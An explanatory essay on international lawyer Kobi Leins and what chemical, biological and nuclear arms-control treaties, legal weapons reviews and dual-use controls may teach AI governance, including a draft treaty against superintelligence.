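# Kobi Leins on what arms control and disarmament can teach AI governance

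## Kobi Leins's work and the weapons treaties she draws on

Arms control means agreements between states to limit weapons, their spread or their use. Disarmament means reducing or eliminating weapons. Together they have produced treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and decades of experience in making such rules work. People who want international rules for artificial intelligence often take that record, and particularly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as a model.

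Kobi Leins is an Australian international lawyer who worked on states' compliance with the bans on chemical and biological weapons before turning to AI. She wrote a book on the law that governs nanomaterials in war and now advises on technical standards for AI. She holds that existing law already covers much new technology, that treaties are slow to make and hard to carry out, and that law is one of several ways to prevent harm.

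### From weapons compliance to AI standards

The Carnegie Council profile *Kobi Leins*, published by the New York ethics institute that has carried much of her writing on AI, traces her career from 2004. That year she was a legal officer at the UN Compensation Commission in Geneva, working on claims for environmental damage after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. In 2005 she worked with states and scientists to raise awareness of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and to improve compliance with them. Many states adopted a matrix she drew up for reviewing their domestic compliance with the CWC. In 2006 she campaigned in New York for the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and afterwards joined the UN Secretariat. She also managed programmes in humanitarian law, human rights and disarmament for the UN and the International Committee of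 the Red Cross.

Her compliance work matters most to what she later said about AI. It dealt with what governments must do at home to keep treaties they have already concluded, so her remarks on implementing the weapons treaties come from practice. In a 2023 interview with the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, she also spoke of a "treaty making background", but her example was the Indigenous peoples declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007 as a non-binding resolution. Her remarks on how states negotiated the weapons treaties therefore draw on her knowledge as a lawyer rather than on practice.

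She then moved towards computing, as a senior research fellow in digital ethics in the University of Melbourne's engineering and IT faculty. In Carnegie Council's *New War Technologies & International Law* (2022), an interview about her book, she said she had been the only lawyer in two computer science and engineering schools. She later worked on data ethics at the bank NAB, and she contributes as an Australian expert to the International Organization for Standardization's work on AI.

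Her biographies differ on which posts she still holds, because some undated ones list roles that have ended. *Dr Kobi Leins*, a page from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, still lists a fellowship at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and an advisory seat at Carnegie Council's AI and equality programme. The UNIDIR fellowship had ended by 2023, when the United States Studies Centre introduced her as a former fellow. The advisory seat has also ended, since Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative* says the programme ran from 2019 to 2024. It is unclear whether she still holds her honorary fellowship at King's College London, because Standards Australia's *Applying the AI Management System Standard for Practical Success* (2024), the announcement of an event that November, lists it after the word "former" in a garbled sentence.

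The same announcement lists her as a member of the national committee on AI standards and an affiliate of ADM+S. Her committee membership is the best documented of her current roles, because it still appears on Ageing Australia's *Dr Kobi Leins*, a speaker page for a 2026 conference. That page also mentions a podcast on AI in Australia that she co-hosts. The United States Studies Centre's *Dr Kobi Leins* lists a non-resident fellowship in the centre's emerging technology programme, but the page is undated.

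### What the three treaty systems prohibit

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. For example, factories use chlorine by the tonne and it isn't on any of the treaty's lists, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to poison people.

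The lists, known as schedules, only identify the chemicals subject to the strictest declaration and inspection rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the declarations and sends its own inspectors. In 2023 it confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles.

The BWC also has a purpose test. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban does not explicitly mention use, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, and in 1996 the BWC's members affirmed that their own treaty rules it out as well. The large difference from the CWC is that the BWC has no inspectors and no organisation of its own, only a support unit with a handful of staff in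 Geneva. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The nuclear system is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a bargain between unequal parties. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) agree not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

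The IAEA, in Vienna, is older than the NPT and does not administer it. It concludes a "safeguards" agreement with each NPT member that has renounced the bomb, and checks that the member's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. No agency has the power to verify whether the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty are keeping their promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

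| Agreement | Opened for signature | In force | Members (2025) | Who checks compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA Statute | 1956 | 1957 | About 180 | Not applicable: the statute founds the agency |
| NPT | 1968 | 1970 | About 190 | IAEA, for the states that have renounced the bomb |
| BWC | 1972 | 1975 | Just under 190 | No inspection body |
| CWC | 1993 | 1997 | 193 | OPCW |

"Arms control" therefore covers some very different arrangements. The CWC and BWC each ban a whole class of weapons for everyone, while the NPT mainly tries to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the states that already had them. Nearly every state belongs to the BWC, but of the three treaties it gives its members the fewest ways to check whether others comply. Leins's compliance work was on the chemical and biological treaties, not the nuclear system that advocates of an international AI agency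 tend to cite.

### Mapping the law before asking for more

Kobi Leins wrote *New War Technologies and International Law* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) after growing irritated at conferences where speakers covered established weapons and left quantum, cyber and nanotechnology to a short session at the end. She kept hearing that no law applied to these newer technologies.

Nanomaterials have structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre; a human hair is roughly 100,000 nanometres wide. Familiar substances can behave differently at this scale. Silver can become toxic, and some particles can pass from the blood into the brain. Article 36 (2017), a British organisation that works on weapons policy, noted that chemical, biological and physical properties merge at the nanoscale, which blurs some of the categories that regulations depend on. Leins concedes that the definitions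 in the CWC and the BWC fit nanomaterials badly, but argues that the treaties still cover them.

She shows this with a method that goes back to her doctorate. In *International Law Applicable to the Use of Nanomaterials in War*, Leins (2019) reviewed three uses of nanomaterials under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to conduct a legal review when it studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. (The British organisation Article 36 takes its name from this provision.) The first use is in thermobaric weapons, which scatter a cloud of fuel and ignite it to produce a long, hot blast. Nanoscale particles have more surface for their mass, which can make the fuel burn faster. The second is optogenetics, a technique that makes nerve cells respond to light so that an operator can switch them on or off. The third is genetic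 modification, which Leins counts as nanoscale because of the size of what it alters.

Leins chose applications that were already in use or in development, and avoided the speculative swarms of tiny robots that other books had covered. For each application, she asked how it affects people and their surroundings, and then which rules are relevant to those effects. She also studied the treaties' negotiating history to see what their drafters had intended. That history has limited weight in legal argument, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties puts the ordinary meaning of the text first and treats drafting history as a supplementary aid.

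The three cases lead to different bodies of law, which is the main reason for choosing them. A thermobaric bomb raises questions that lawyers ask of any explosive, such as whether its user can keep the blast away from civilians, but altering someone's memory or perception does not. Leins told Carnegie Council that the laws of war are clear about permanent injury, so for reversible effects on the brain she turned to human rights law and argued by analogy with the ban on torture. She saw no sense in a treaty on nanomaterials as such, because "nano" describes a size, and states have no treaty that covers large things as a class.

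The exercise also revealed gaps, including one in the Environmental Modification Convention, a 1970s treaty against manipulating the environment as a weapon, which Leins found dormant. The treaty covers deliberate manipulation with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Leins worries about toxic residues that build up in soil and water after a war, whether or not anyone intended them to, and she thinks intent is too hard to prove. But removing the intent requirement would change the law, so the existing treaty is at most a starting point here.

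Another gap is in the Article 36 review itself. In 2023 Leins told the United States Studies Centre that these reviews were "no longer fit for purpose". She said reviewers know how to measure the damage a bullet does, but lawyers working without scientists cannot judge an invisible material. It is also unclear when the review should happen, because a university project with defence funding may be years from producing anything that looks like a weapon, and by then the military has already paid for it.

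Leins calls the book a map, and she has summed up its approach in three questions: "What exists now, what is missing, what is new?" She has also used this approach outside warfare, in a project on Australian cyber law. According to Carnegie Council, the first phase charted the laws in force, the second was to identify gaps, and the third was to produce a matrix that other countries could use to do the same. *Kobi Leins*, a profile by the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, says the first phase became a partly crowd-sourced online guide for lawyers.

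The book is relevant to AI more for this procedure than for what it says about nanomaterials. "AI", like "nano", covers uses that have little in common legally. A lawyer would look to different rules for a system that picks targets, one that screens job applicants and one that predicts which molecules are poisonous. Leins drew the parallel herself in 2023, when she said that people were calling for new AI laws while overlooking a great deal of law that already applied.

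Even so, she did not find existing law adequate everywhere. In the same interview she said Australia's Privacy Act was unfit for purpose because it defined personal information much more narrowly than the European Union did, while anyone who combined two or three data sets could identify a person from supposedly anonymous records. Sorting by use also works best when someone does something recognisable with a system. It is less useful for dangers that arise while a company is still building one, a limitation she did not address in the interview.

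### How far the evidence for her views goes

The thesis and the book are the firmest evidence, and they are about nanomaterials. Her writing on AI is mostly short articles, often with co-authors. Carnegie Council's profile of Leins lists five between October 2021 and June 2023, on subjects such as neurotechnology, human control of automated systems and who sets the terms of debate about AI. She compares AI with the weapons treaties mostly in the two interviews of 2022 and 2023.

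Some of what Leins says in interviews needs checking. She told the United States Studies Centre, for instance, that the CWC's members regularly update its list of chemicals. In the treaty's first 25 years they changed the list once, with a set of additions that took effect in 2020, after the Novichok poisonings in England. The slip matters for AI because proposals for a treaty often assume that its members could keep a technical list current.

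Her public work since 2023 has had less to do with treaties. In June 2024 she hosted a Carnegie Council podcast with the linguist Emily Bender on the language people use about automated systems. Her name is not in the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*, which lists the 245 submissions to the Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI. ADM+S made a submission, as did the Responsible Innovation Lab at the Australian National University, which has a page about her titled *Dr. Kobi Leins*. But a group's submission is poor evidence of what one affiliate thinks.

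The November 2024 event was about a standard for how organisations manage AI. Standards Australia promised that Leins would explain why "compliance and rules-based approaches are no longer fit for purpose". The wording is the organiser's, and the audience was companies, not states, but it would be an odd way to describe a talk by someone who argues that AI needs only existing rules.

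## Applying existing law before negotiating new treaties

Kobi Leins objects to starting with a new treaty partly because treaties take so long to negotiate. In a 2022 Carnegie Council interview about her book, she said she asks people who call for new law whether they have ever been to a treaty negotiation, and that most have not. She gave the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took almost a decade to negotiate even though industry supported it and a number of states were already pushing for it. She also doubted that the politics of 2022 would allow much new law.

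She also thinks new treaties are often unnecessary, because old ones can cover technologies their drafters never imagined, and that asking for new ones can do damage. In 2023 she told the United States Studies Centre that people often call for new law to deflect attention from the rules already in force, and that she saw this happening with AI too. So she wants states to map the law they have, say publicly that it covers the new technology, and negotiate only over any gaps.

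The point about time fits some treaties better than others. "Almost a decade" is right for the CWC if we count from 1984, when states gave their negotiators in Geneva a full mandate to draft it, to 1992, when they finished the text. It took almost five more years to enter into force. But the BWC went from a British draft in 1969 to signature in 1972. In her thesis, Leins describes a 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, which states agreed before anyone had used such a weapon in battle. Neither the BWC nor the laser protocol has inspectors, and neither threatened a large civilian industry. A treaty on AI would probably have to deal with both inspections and a large civilian industry.

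The charge of deflection is harder to assess, because it is about motives and she named nobody. In her thesis she mentions that Microsoft had called for a Geneva-style convention on cyberattacks, but she doesn't accuse the company of deflection. A weaker version of the charge, which doesn't depend on motives, is that if enough people say no law covers a technology, a government that misuses it can say so too.

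### How an old treaty reaches a new weapon

Under the Vienna Convention, lawyers must also read a treaty in the light of its purpose. Leins relies heavily on this rule and uses drafting history to show what the purpose was. Her best example is poison gas. In 1899 states banned projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915 and later argued that it had fired no projectiles. To rule out that argument, states wrote the 1925 Geneva Protocol to prohibit poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Leins reads those words as covering nanomaterials that an army uses for their toxicity. The drafting history supports her reading only because the text is already broad.

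Similarly, the CWC's general purpose criterion defines a chemical weapon by what its holder intends, so the treaty covers chemicals that nobody had invented when states wrote it. Leins noted in 2022 that machine learning used to search for new drugs could also find new poisons, and argued that these would still fall under the CWC or the BWC. That is right about the product, because a nerve agent made to kill people is illegal whether a chemist or an AI model came up with the molecule.

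For cases that no treaty covers, Leins turns to the Martens Clause. Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, after the delegates had failed to agree on a preamble. Under the clause, civilians and soldiers remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" when no specific rule applies. Leins calls it her favourite thing in law. She puts it in everyday terms by asking whether most people would go "ew", and she applies that test to uses of data as well as to weapons. However, the clause is part of the law of armed conflict, so it is only an ethical test for commercial data.

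In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. But even with the clause, the judges could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. Disgust is also a weaker guide to AI than to poison gas, because people don't yet agree on which uses of AI are repugnant.

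Leins most often recommends a simpler remedy, which is that treaty members should state at their regular meetings that the treaty covers the new technology. The members of the BWC and the CWC hold review conferences about every five years, and the OPCW also has a scientific advisory board. In 2018 the board reported that nanoparticles used to deliver a chemical agent would be a prohibited delivery system. The board can only advise. A statement agreed on by the members has more weight because, under the Vienna Convention, lawyers must take into account later agreements about a treaty's meaning.

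Clarifying an existing treaty is quicker than negotiating a new one, but it needs the cooperation of the same governments. The CWC's members managed this in 2021 when, after years of argument, they decided by 85 votes to 10 that the treaty does not let police spray people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system. However, their review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without a final report, which requires consensus.

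### Silver under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Leins uses silver as an example of a substance that changes at the nanoscale. Suppose a military laboratory mills silver into a powder fine enough to inhale. The CWC defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its chemical action on life processes. The definition doesn't mention particle size. Silver nanoparticles release ions that damage cells, so a powder that could injure people in this way would qualify as a toxic chemical.

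A particle that did harm just by lodging in the lungs, as asbestos fibres do, might not qualify as a chemical weapon, since that is not obviously chemical action. Leins thinks this seldom matters, because older bans on poison in war would apply anyway. But those bans cover only use, so they would not stop a state from making and storing such particles.

Whether the powder is legal also depends on what the laboratory intends to do with it. Hospitals use silver nanoparticles in wound dressings to kill bacteria. If the laboratory is developing dressings, its powder is legal as long as the type and amount fit that work. If it plans to spread the powder over enemy troops to poison them, the powder is a chemical weapon, even though silver isn't on any of the treaty's lists.

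In the interview, Leins said that the CWC does not prohibit silver. This is true but could mislead, because the treaty bans no chemical for every purpose. Even sarin is legal in very small quantities for medical and protective research, according to Chemistry World.

The lists matter for enforcement. Because silver is not on them, the laboratory would not have to declare its powder as a listed chemical, and the OPCW would not routinely inspect it as one. In her thesis, Leins suggests that states could add nanomaterials to the lists as scientists learn which are toxic. This would require members to keep the lists up to date. Leins said in 2023 that they already do, but she was mistaken.

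Members have changed the lists once, after someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018. Costanzi Research traces two proposals for new entries to that attack, one of them from the United States and other countries. Members approved the changes on 27 November 2019, according to a note the OPCW (2019) sent them. ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019) quoted the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, calling it the first update in the treaty's history. Leins already knew of the problem, as her thesis cites a 2009 complaint by Margaret Kosal, a scholar of technology and security, that the lists had not changed since 1997.

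The procedure was fairly quick once members agreed. The additions took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the formal notification, and no state had to ratify them (OPCW, 2020). According to DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, a notice from Australia's foreign ministry, the national regulator consulted industry and found that nobody in the country had ever been interested in producing or using these chemicals. Australia changed its regulations on the same day the treaty changed. The decision was about as easy as such decisions get, because the chemicals had no market and an attack had just shown the danger. Members who tried to list a commercially valuable nanomaterial or AI model would meet more resistance.

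Her mistake does little harm to her main argument. Novichoks made for use as poisons were already chemical weapons in 2018 under the general purpose criterion. Listing them brought them under the strictest rules on declaration and inspection.

### The Environmental Modification Convention

The silver powder was an easy case because the laboratory meant to poison people. If a bomb scatters toxic particles over farmland as a side effect, the CWC does not apply. Leins looks to the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) for this kind of harm.

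The treaty was a response to the Vietnam War. American forces had sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange to strip away forest cover and seeded clouds to lengthen the rainy season and make roads impassable. States drafted ENMOD in 1976 and limited its ban to manipulation with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, any one of which is enough. The negotiators explained that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season, and "severe" meant serious harm to human life or to natural and economic resources.

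Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted a year after ENMOD, uses almost the same words but joins them with "and", and its "long-term" means decades. However, it also covers damage that an army should have expected, even if it didn't intend it. Each treaty therefore has part of what Leins is looking for. ENMOD has the lower threshold but requires deliberate manipulation, while the Protocol covers side effects but only if the damage is enormous.

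ENMOD's members last held a review conference in 1992. Leins objects to the treaty's reliance on intent because a government can always say it didn't know what a new material would do, and that may even be true. In the interview, she still saw the treaty as a basis for a new discussion. In her thesis, however, she writes that ENMOD applies so rarely that it is almost irrelevant, that no environmental law she examined gives adequate protection against toxic nanoparticles, and that states should negotiate new treaties.

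This exception is easy to miss because she said flatly in the same 2022 interview that "we don't" need new law for emerging weapons. Her considered position is that existing law is adequate for most military uses of nanomaterials but not for their effects on the environment. This distinction is relevant to AI because the old treaties support her argument well where someone intends harm, but much less well where the harm is slow, unintended or hard to trace.

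### Political will and open violations

Anja Kaspersen, the Carnegie Council fellow who interviewed Leins, suggested that the bigger problem was states' unwillingness to apply existing law, and asked whether new treaties would help at all. Leins answered that people break domestic law all the time and nobody concludes that courts are pointless. The comparison is limited because states, unlike burglars, can often refuse a court's jurisdiction. But Kaspersen's objection weakens the case for new treaties at least as much as it weakens Leins's position, since a government that ignores an old treaty can also ignore a new one or never join it.

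The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who was in the audience, asked what reason there was not to be pessimistic. He cited the complexity of the technologies and the lack of will and money for oversight, and said that soon after states ban cluster bombs, someone drops them. Leins replied that support for disarmament rises and falls as generations forget what war was like, and that 2022 was a low point. She wanted something in writing so that when the new weapons reached the battlefield, nobody could say the law did not cover them.

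Her reply does not supply the missing political will, but it is a reason to do the legal work while that will is lacking. The thesis has better evidence than she gave Wallach. According to the thesis, Iraq's chemical attacks on Iranian soldiers in the 1980s, and on Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, created the appetite for negotiating the CWC. Terrible as they are, open violations of one treaty can therefore help bring about a stronger one.

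### The case for a new AI treaty

The weapons treaties apply to AI when someone uses it to make a prohibited weapon or builds it into one, for example as the guidance system for a device that sprays nerve agent. A company that trains a general model to write software and answer questions does neither. It has no hostile purpose, so a treaty that bans things based on their purpose does not cover it.

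The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not close this gap, because it leaves out national defence and most research and development done before a system is released. It does require members to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, which is close to Leins's approach, and negotiators finished it in about two years.

People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything, see developing it as the dangerous part. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns that such AI could kill everyone. He argued that the rules have to be global because superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, no matter who built it. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build, which he compared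 to driving towards a cliff in fog. The treaty would therefore halt development well before that point by banning the training runs that use the most computation, along with research that makes AI more capable. An international body would monitor AI chips.

A draft from that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, partly because someone might create it by accident. Leins found that ENMOD, which depends on intent, does not cover people who cause a disaster without meaning to. The draft avoids this weakness by restricting the activities whatever their purpose.

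Scher cited the CWC, the BWC and the NPT as precedents for a treaty of this kind, but acknowledged differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and most people already regard chemical and biological weapons as dangerous. AI also involves far more money. He put the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out to protect the ozone layer at around $10 billion, and the value of the chipmaker Nvidia at $4 trillion, although comparing a market with a share valuation gives only a rough sense of scale. In the treaty's favour, he argued that a bomb gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too. If governments believed this, they would have a strong reason to sign.

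Leins may not believe it, since she said in 2023 that people overestimate the power of these systems, though AI has advanced a great deal since then. Her rule about applying existing law first doesn't count against the proposal, because mapping the law shows that the weapons treaties don't cover the development of general AI. Her point about time is the stronger objection. Scher wants the treaty soon, but it would need the consent of the states and companies with the most to lose. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 13 years from its negotiating mandate to its entry into force.

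Another option is to negotiate separate agreements on specific problems. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, recommends starting with AI in armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, on the grounds that states can settle narrow questions more easily. This approach resembles Leins's habit of sorting a technology by its uses. But narrow negotiations can also be slow. States first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva at informal meetings of experts in 2014, began formal talks in 2017, and still had no treaty by 2025. A ban on machines that choose their own targets would also not restrict the training of general models.

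## Dual use and the controls that work outside treaties

A general AI model that helps one person write software may help another break into a hospital's computers. Arms control specialists call this dual use. Kobi Leins applies the term to every tool, because, as she said in her 2022 interview with Carnegie Council, someone can always find a harmful way to use it. She began with one of the oldest known skulls, which was found near weapons and had worn teeth that suggested its owner had reached old age. She said the stones that helped a group provide for a vulnerable person also helped protect the group. Her modern example was the use of passenger planes as weapons in New York.

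Tom Philbeck, who was in the audience, worried that if people can use anything to do harm, a developer can say that technology is just a tool and only the user is responsible. Opponents of gun control make the same argument when they say that people, not guns, kill people. Philbeck asked how Leins distinguished the two ideas.

She replied that Australia has tighter gun rules, fewer guns and fewer gun deaths than the United States, so regulating a tool makes sense even though a person pulls the trigger. She also said that no tool is neutral, because people build each one for a purpose and their values shape it. Later she cited the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that low bridges over New York's parkways were meant to keep out buses and the people who rode them. Other scholars have disputed that story, partly because the parkways' rules barred buses anyway.

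The comparison with guns is a better reply to Philbeck than the point about purpose. Dual use is a problem when someone uses a tool against its builders' purpose, such as using drug-discovery software to look for poisons when its developers want to cure diseases. But developers also decide what a system will refuse to do, who can use it and whether it keeps records. They bear some responsibility for those choices, whatever they intended the system for.

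Leins's definition is too broad to tell a regulator what to control, since a rule that covered everything open to misuse would cover kitchen knives. She partly allowed for this by saying that some technologies are quite obviously open to misuse, and that even a small risk matters if the harm would be huge. A regulator could rank technologies by those two considerations, but she didn't develop them into a test. The CWC avoids this problem because its general purpose criterion depends on the holder's intent.

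A broad definition does have the advantage of being harder to game, which Leins saw in her corporate work. She told the United States Studies Centre in 2023 that if a company reviews only "AI" or "machine learning", data scientists start to describe their systems as basic modelling, when a closer look shows something far more complex. A broad definition is therefore useful for choosing which projects to review initially, even if a narrower one is better for deciding which to restrict.

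The concept of dual use also doesn't cover some of the harm AI can do. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) agree with Leins that AI is inherently dual-use, but they distinguish deliberate misuse from accidents and from slower damage to society. A regulator who looked only for misuse would miss, for example, that generative AI can erode trust in public debate even when most of its users mean no harm.

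### Who decides what researchers publish

Two years before the Carnegie Council interview, Leins had described dual use more precisely, as a situation in which a system developed for one purpose can be used for another. The description appears in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), which she wrote with Jey Han Lau and Timothy Baldwin, colleagues in computing at the University of Melbourne. They were responding to a 2019 conference paper about a model trained on Chinese court records to predict prison terms. The researchers who trained it had removed defendants' first names but not their surnames, and mentioned no ethical review. Leins and her colleagues asked whether the conference should have accepted the 2019 paper, and who should have decided.

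They concluded that the model's intended use was a bigger problem than dual use, because they thought decisions about a person's freedom arguably shouldn't involve an algorithm at all. This distinction is missing from the 2022 interview. When a system's intended use does harm, a regulator has to object to that use.

Leins and colleagues illustrated dual use with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would adapt it to write propaganda, so it released only a small version at first. Some researchers accused the company of creating hype. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages over nine months and studied misuse with other organisations. It found little evidence of misuse and published the full model that November. Leins and colleagues praised this work but noted that it was voluntary and that not every institution had the resources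 to do the same.

The 2020 paper compared OpenAI's case with that of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had found a way to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. When he submitted the research to an American journal, the Dutch government required him to apply for an export licence, which it later granted. Fouchier therefore faced a government with the legal power to stop him, while OpenAI answered only to itself. The paper also said that export controls do not govern algorithms, but that is out of date because governments have since restricted some AI-related technology.

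The three did not settle who should decide. They doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in their field, had the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try. They suggested that researchers who release code or a model through its conferences could attach a structured risk assessment and a plan for managing any risks, and they raised the idea of a central registry. A conference could enforce this by rejecting papers, but researchers can post a rejected paper online, and a company that sells access to a model doesn't need a conference's approval.

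### One technology across several treaties

Leins also worries about technologies being used in combination. Specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons traditionally work on separate treaties, but she expects armies to use new technologies together. AI makes this separation harder to justify because it can speed up research in several fields at once. Her example was the drug-discovery software that could also find poisons. Two months before the interview, Fabio Urbina and colleagues had published a paper showing that a commercial drug-discovery model could propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some related to known chemical weapons.

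Turning a predicted molecule into a weapon still takes skill, ingredients and equipment. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most current assessment of how far AI changes this. A temporary group of 15 advisers from science and industry studied the question during 2025. They found that AI can now do some of the planning that used to depend on an experienced chemist. They also looked at automated laboratories that customers run over the internet, where a person could in principle order an experiment without touching any chemicals. Authorities who watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The advisers presented this mainly as a risk to prepare for, since most such laboratories are still in advanced research settings.

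Their findings support what Leins said about divided expertise. Many of the important advances in AI come from outside chemistry, which is a challenge for an organisation whose expertise is in chemical weapons. The OPCW also has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the advisers' 16 recommendations rely mostly on persuasion where they address misuse. They want the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer chemical-design software, make those companies aware of the risks, and work with AI developers and scientific journals. They also want it to draw up warning signs that national authorities could use to recognise misuse. Other recommendations are about the organisation's own work, such as hiring data scientists and using AI to process members' declarations.

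AI is also accelerating biological research, according to *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. But the BWC's support unit is so small that it would struggle to produce a study like the OPCW's. The overlap with AI is probably less urgent for nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle to building them is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which software cannot supply.

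Governments also separate civilian AI from military AI. In *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, a blog post for the UN's disarmament office, Ovink pointed out that the UN's Global Digital Compact leaves out military uses, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out civilian ones. Neither process deals properly with a civilian system that someone turns into a weapon. Leins proposes to remedy such divisions by giving more influence to generalists like herself, who can translate between scientists, lawyers and diplomats. That would help people notice a problem but would not give any institution the authority to act on it.

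### Legal reviews of new weapons

The legal reviews that Article 36 requires are meant to catch an unlawful weapon before an army uses it. Leins called them no longer fit for purpose and wanted scientists to work alongside the lawyers. But she doubted that many of the scientists who understand the technology could judge it independently, because they are "deeply embedded in Defence".

Leins illustrated the uncertainty over timing with a scientist she had met at a defence conference. He was studying how to stop enzymes in the human body from working, which can kill. When she asked whether he had thought about how people would use this, he answered that it was really interesting research. She doubted that university ethics boards understood such projects any better.

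The law is clearer about timing than she suggests. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that the duty begins as soon as a state studies a new weapon, even if it pays a university to do the research. An early review can be fairly light. If a state develops surveillance software for its police, it must review the software once it sees a military use. By this reasoning, the enzyme project would need a review if a state were funding it as weapons research, though in practice the funder and the scientist could both call it medicine.

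Buchan is closer to Leins on expertise. A lone official or a commander in the field may carry out a review, but the reviewer must understand the weapon well enough to judge it. For AI, that means working closely with technical experts, and even they may not be able to explain why a system behaves as it does. A weapon might distinguish soldiers from civilians in every test and still fail in an unfamiliar setting. Buchan therefore suggests that reviewers attach conditions. If an armed driverless vehicle identifies targets accurately only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, the reviewer can tell commanders so.

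Many states appear to ignore the rule, and most seem not to conduct even the reviews that Leins criticised. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Those that do usually keep the results secret.

Other lawyers want to adapt the reviews. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja call them a "potent safeguard" but say that AI needs a different approach. The procedure was designed around a single purchase, but developers keep changing the software. The developer may also hold the best test data, and contracts or trade secrets can prevent it from sharing that data. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), recommend following the practice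 for cyber weapons, which is to start as early as possible, combine legal, military and technical opinion, and repeat the review after any significant change. Australia's defence department goes further and intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks the law requires a new review only after a material change, but it is hard to say when a system that keeps learning has changed materially.

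These proposals would bring in the scientists Leins wanted, but they would do little to make the reviews independent, because a defence ministry would still be reviewing weapons it wants to buy. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but according to Goussac and Liivoja the idea did not win wide support.

Dual use also falls largely outside Article 36 reviews, however good the reviewers are, because they must assess how a state expects to use a weapon but need not consider every way someone might misuse it. The review is also legal rather than ethical. Buchan thinks even the Martens Clause, which Leins treats as a test of public disgust, only helps lawyers interpret other rules. A general model that a company sells to the public needs no review until a state considers using it in war.

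### Scientists, whistleblowers and licences

Leins regards law as a tool to reach for "at the end of the road", and she said in 2022 that no single tool is enough to prevent harm. Another tool is the "web of prevention", an old idea that she seems to have credited to the Red Cross. It combines rules with education, professional norms and oversight, so that scientists recognise the risks in their own work and feel able to speak up. *Double Edged Helix*, from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, similarly supports education and training in biotechnology because UN agreements often lack binding enforcement and cannot easily keep up with research around the world.

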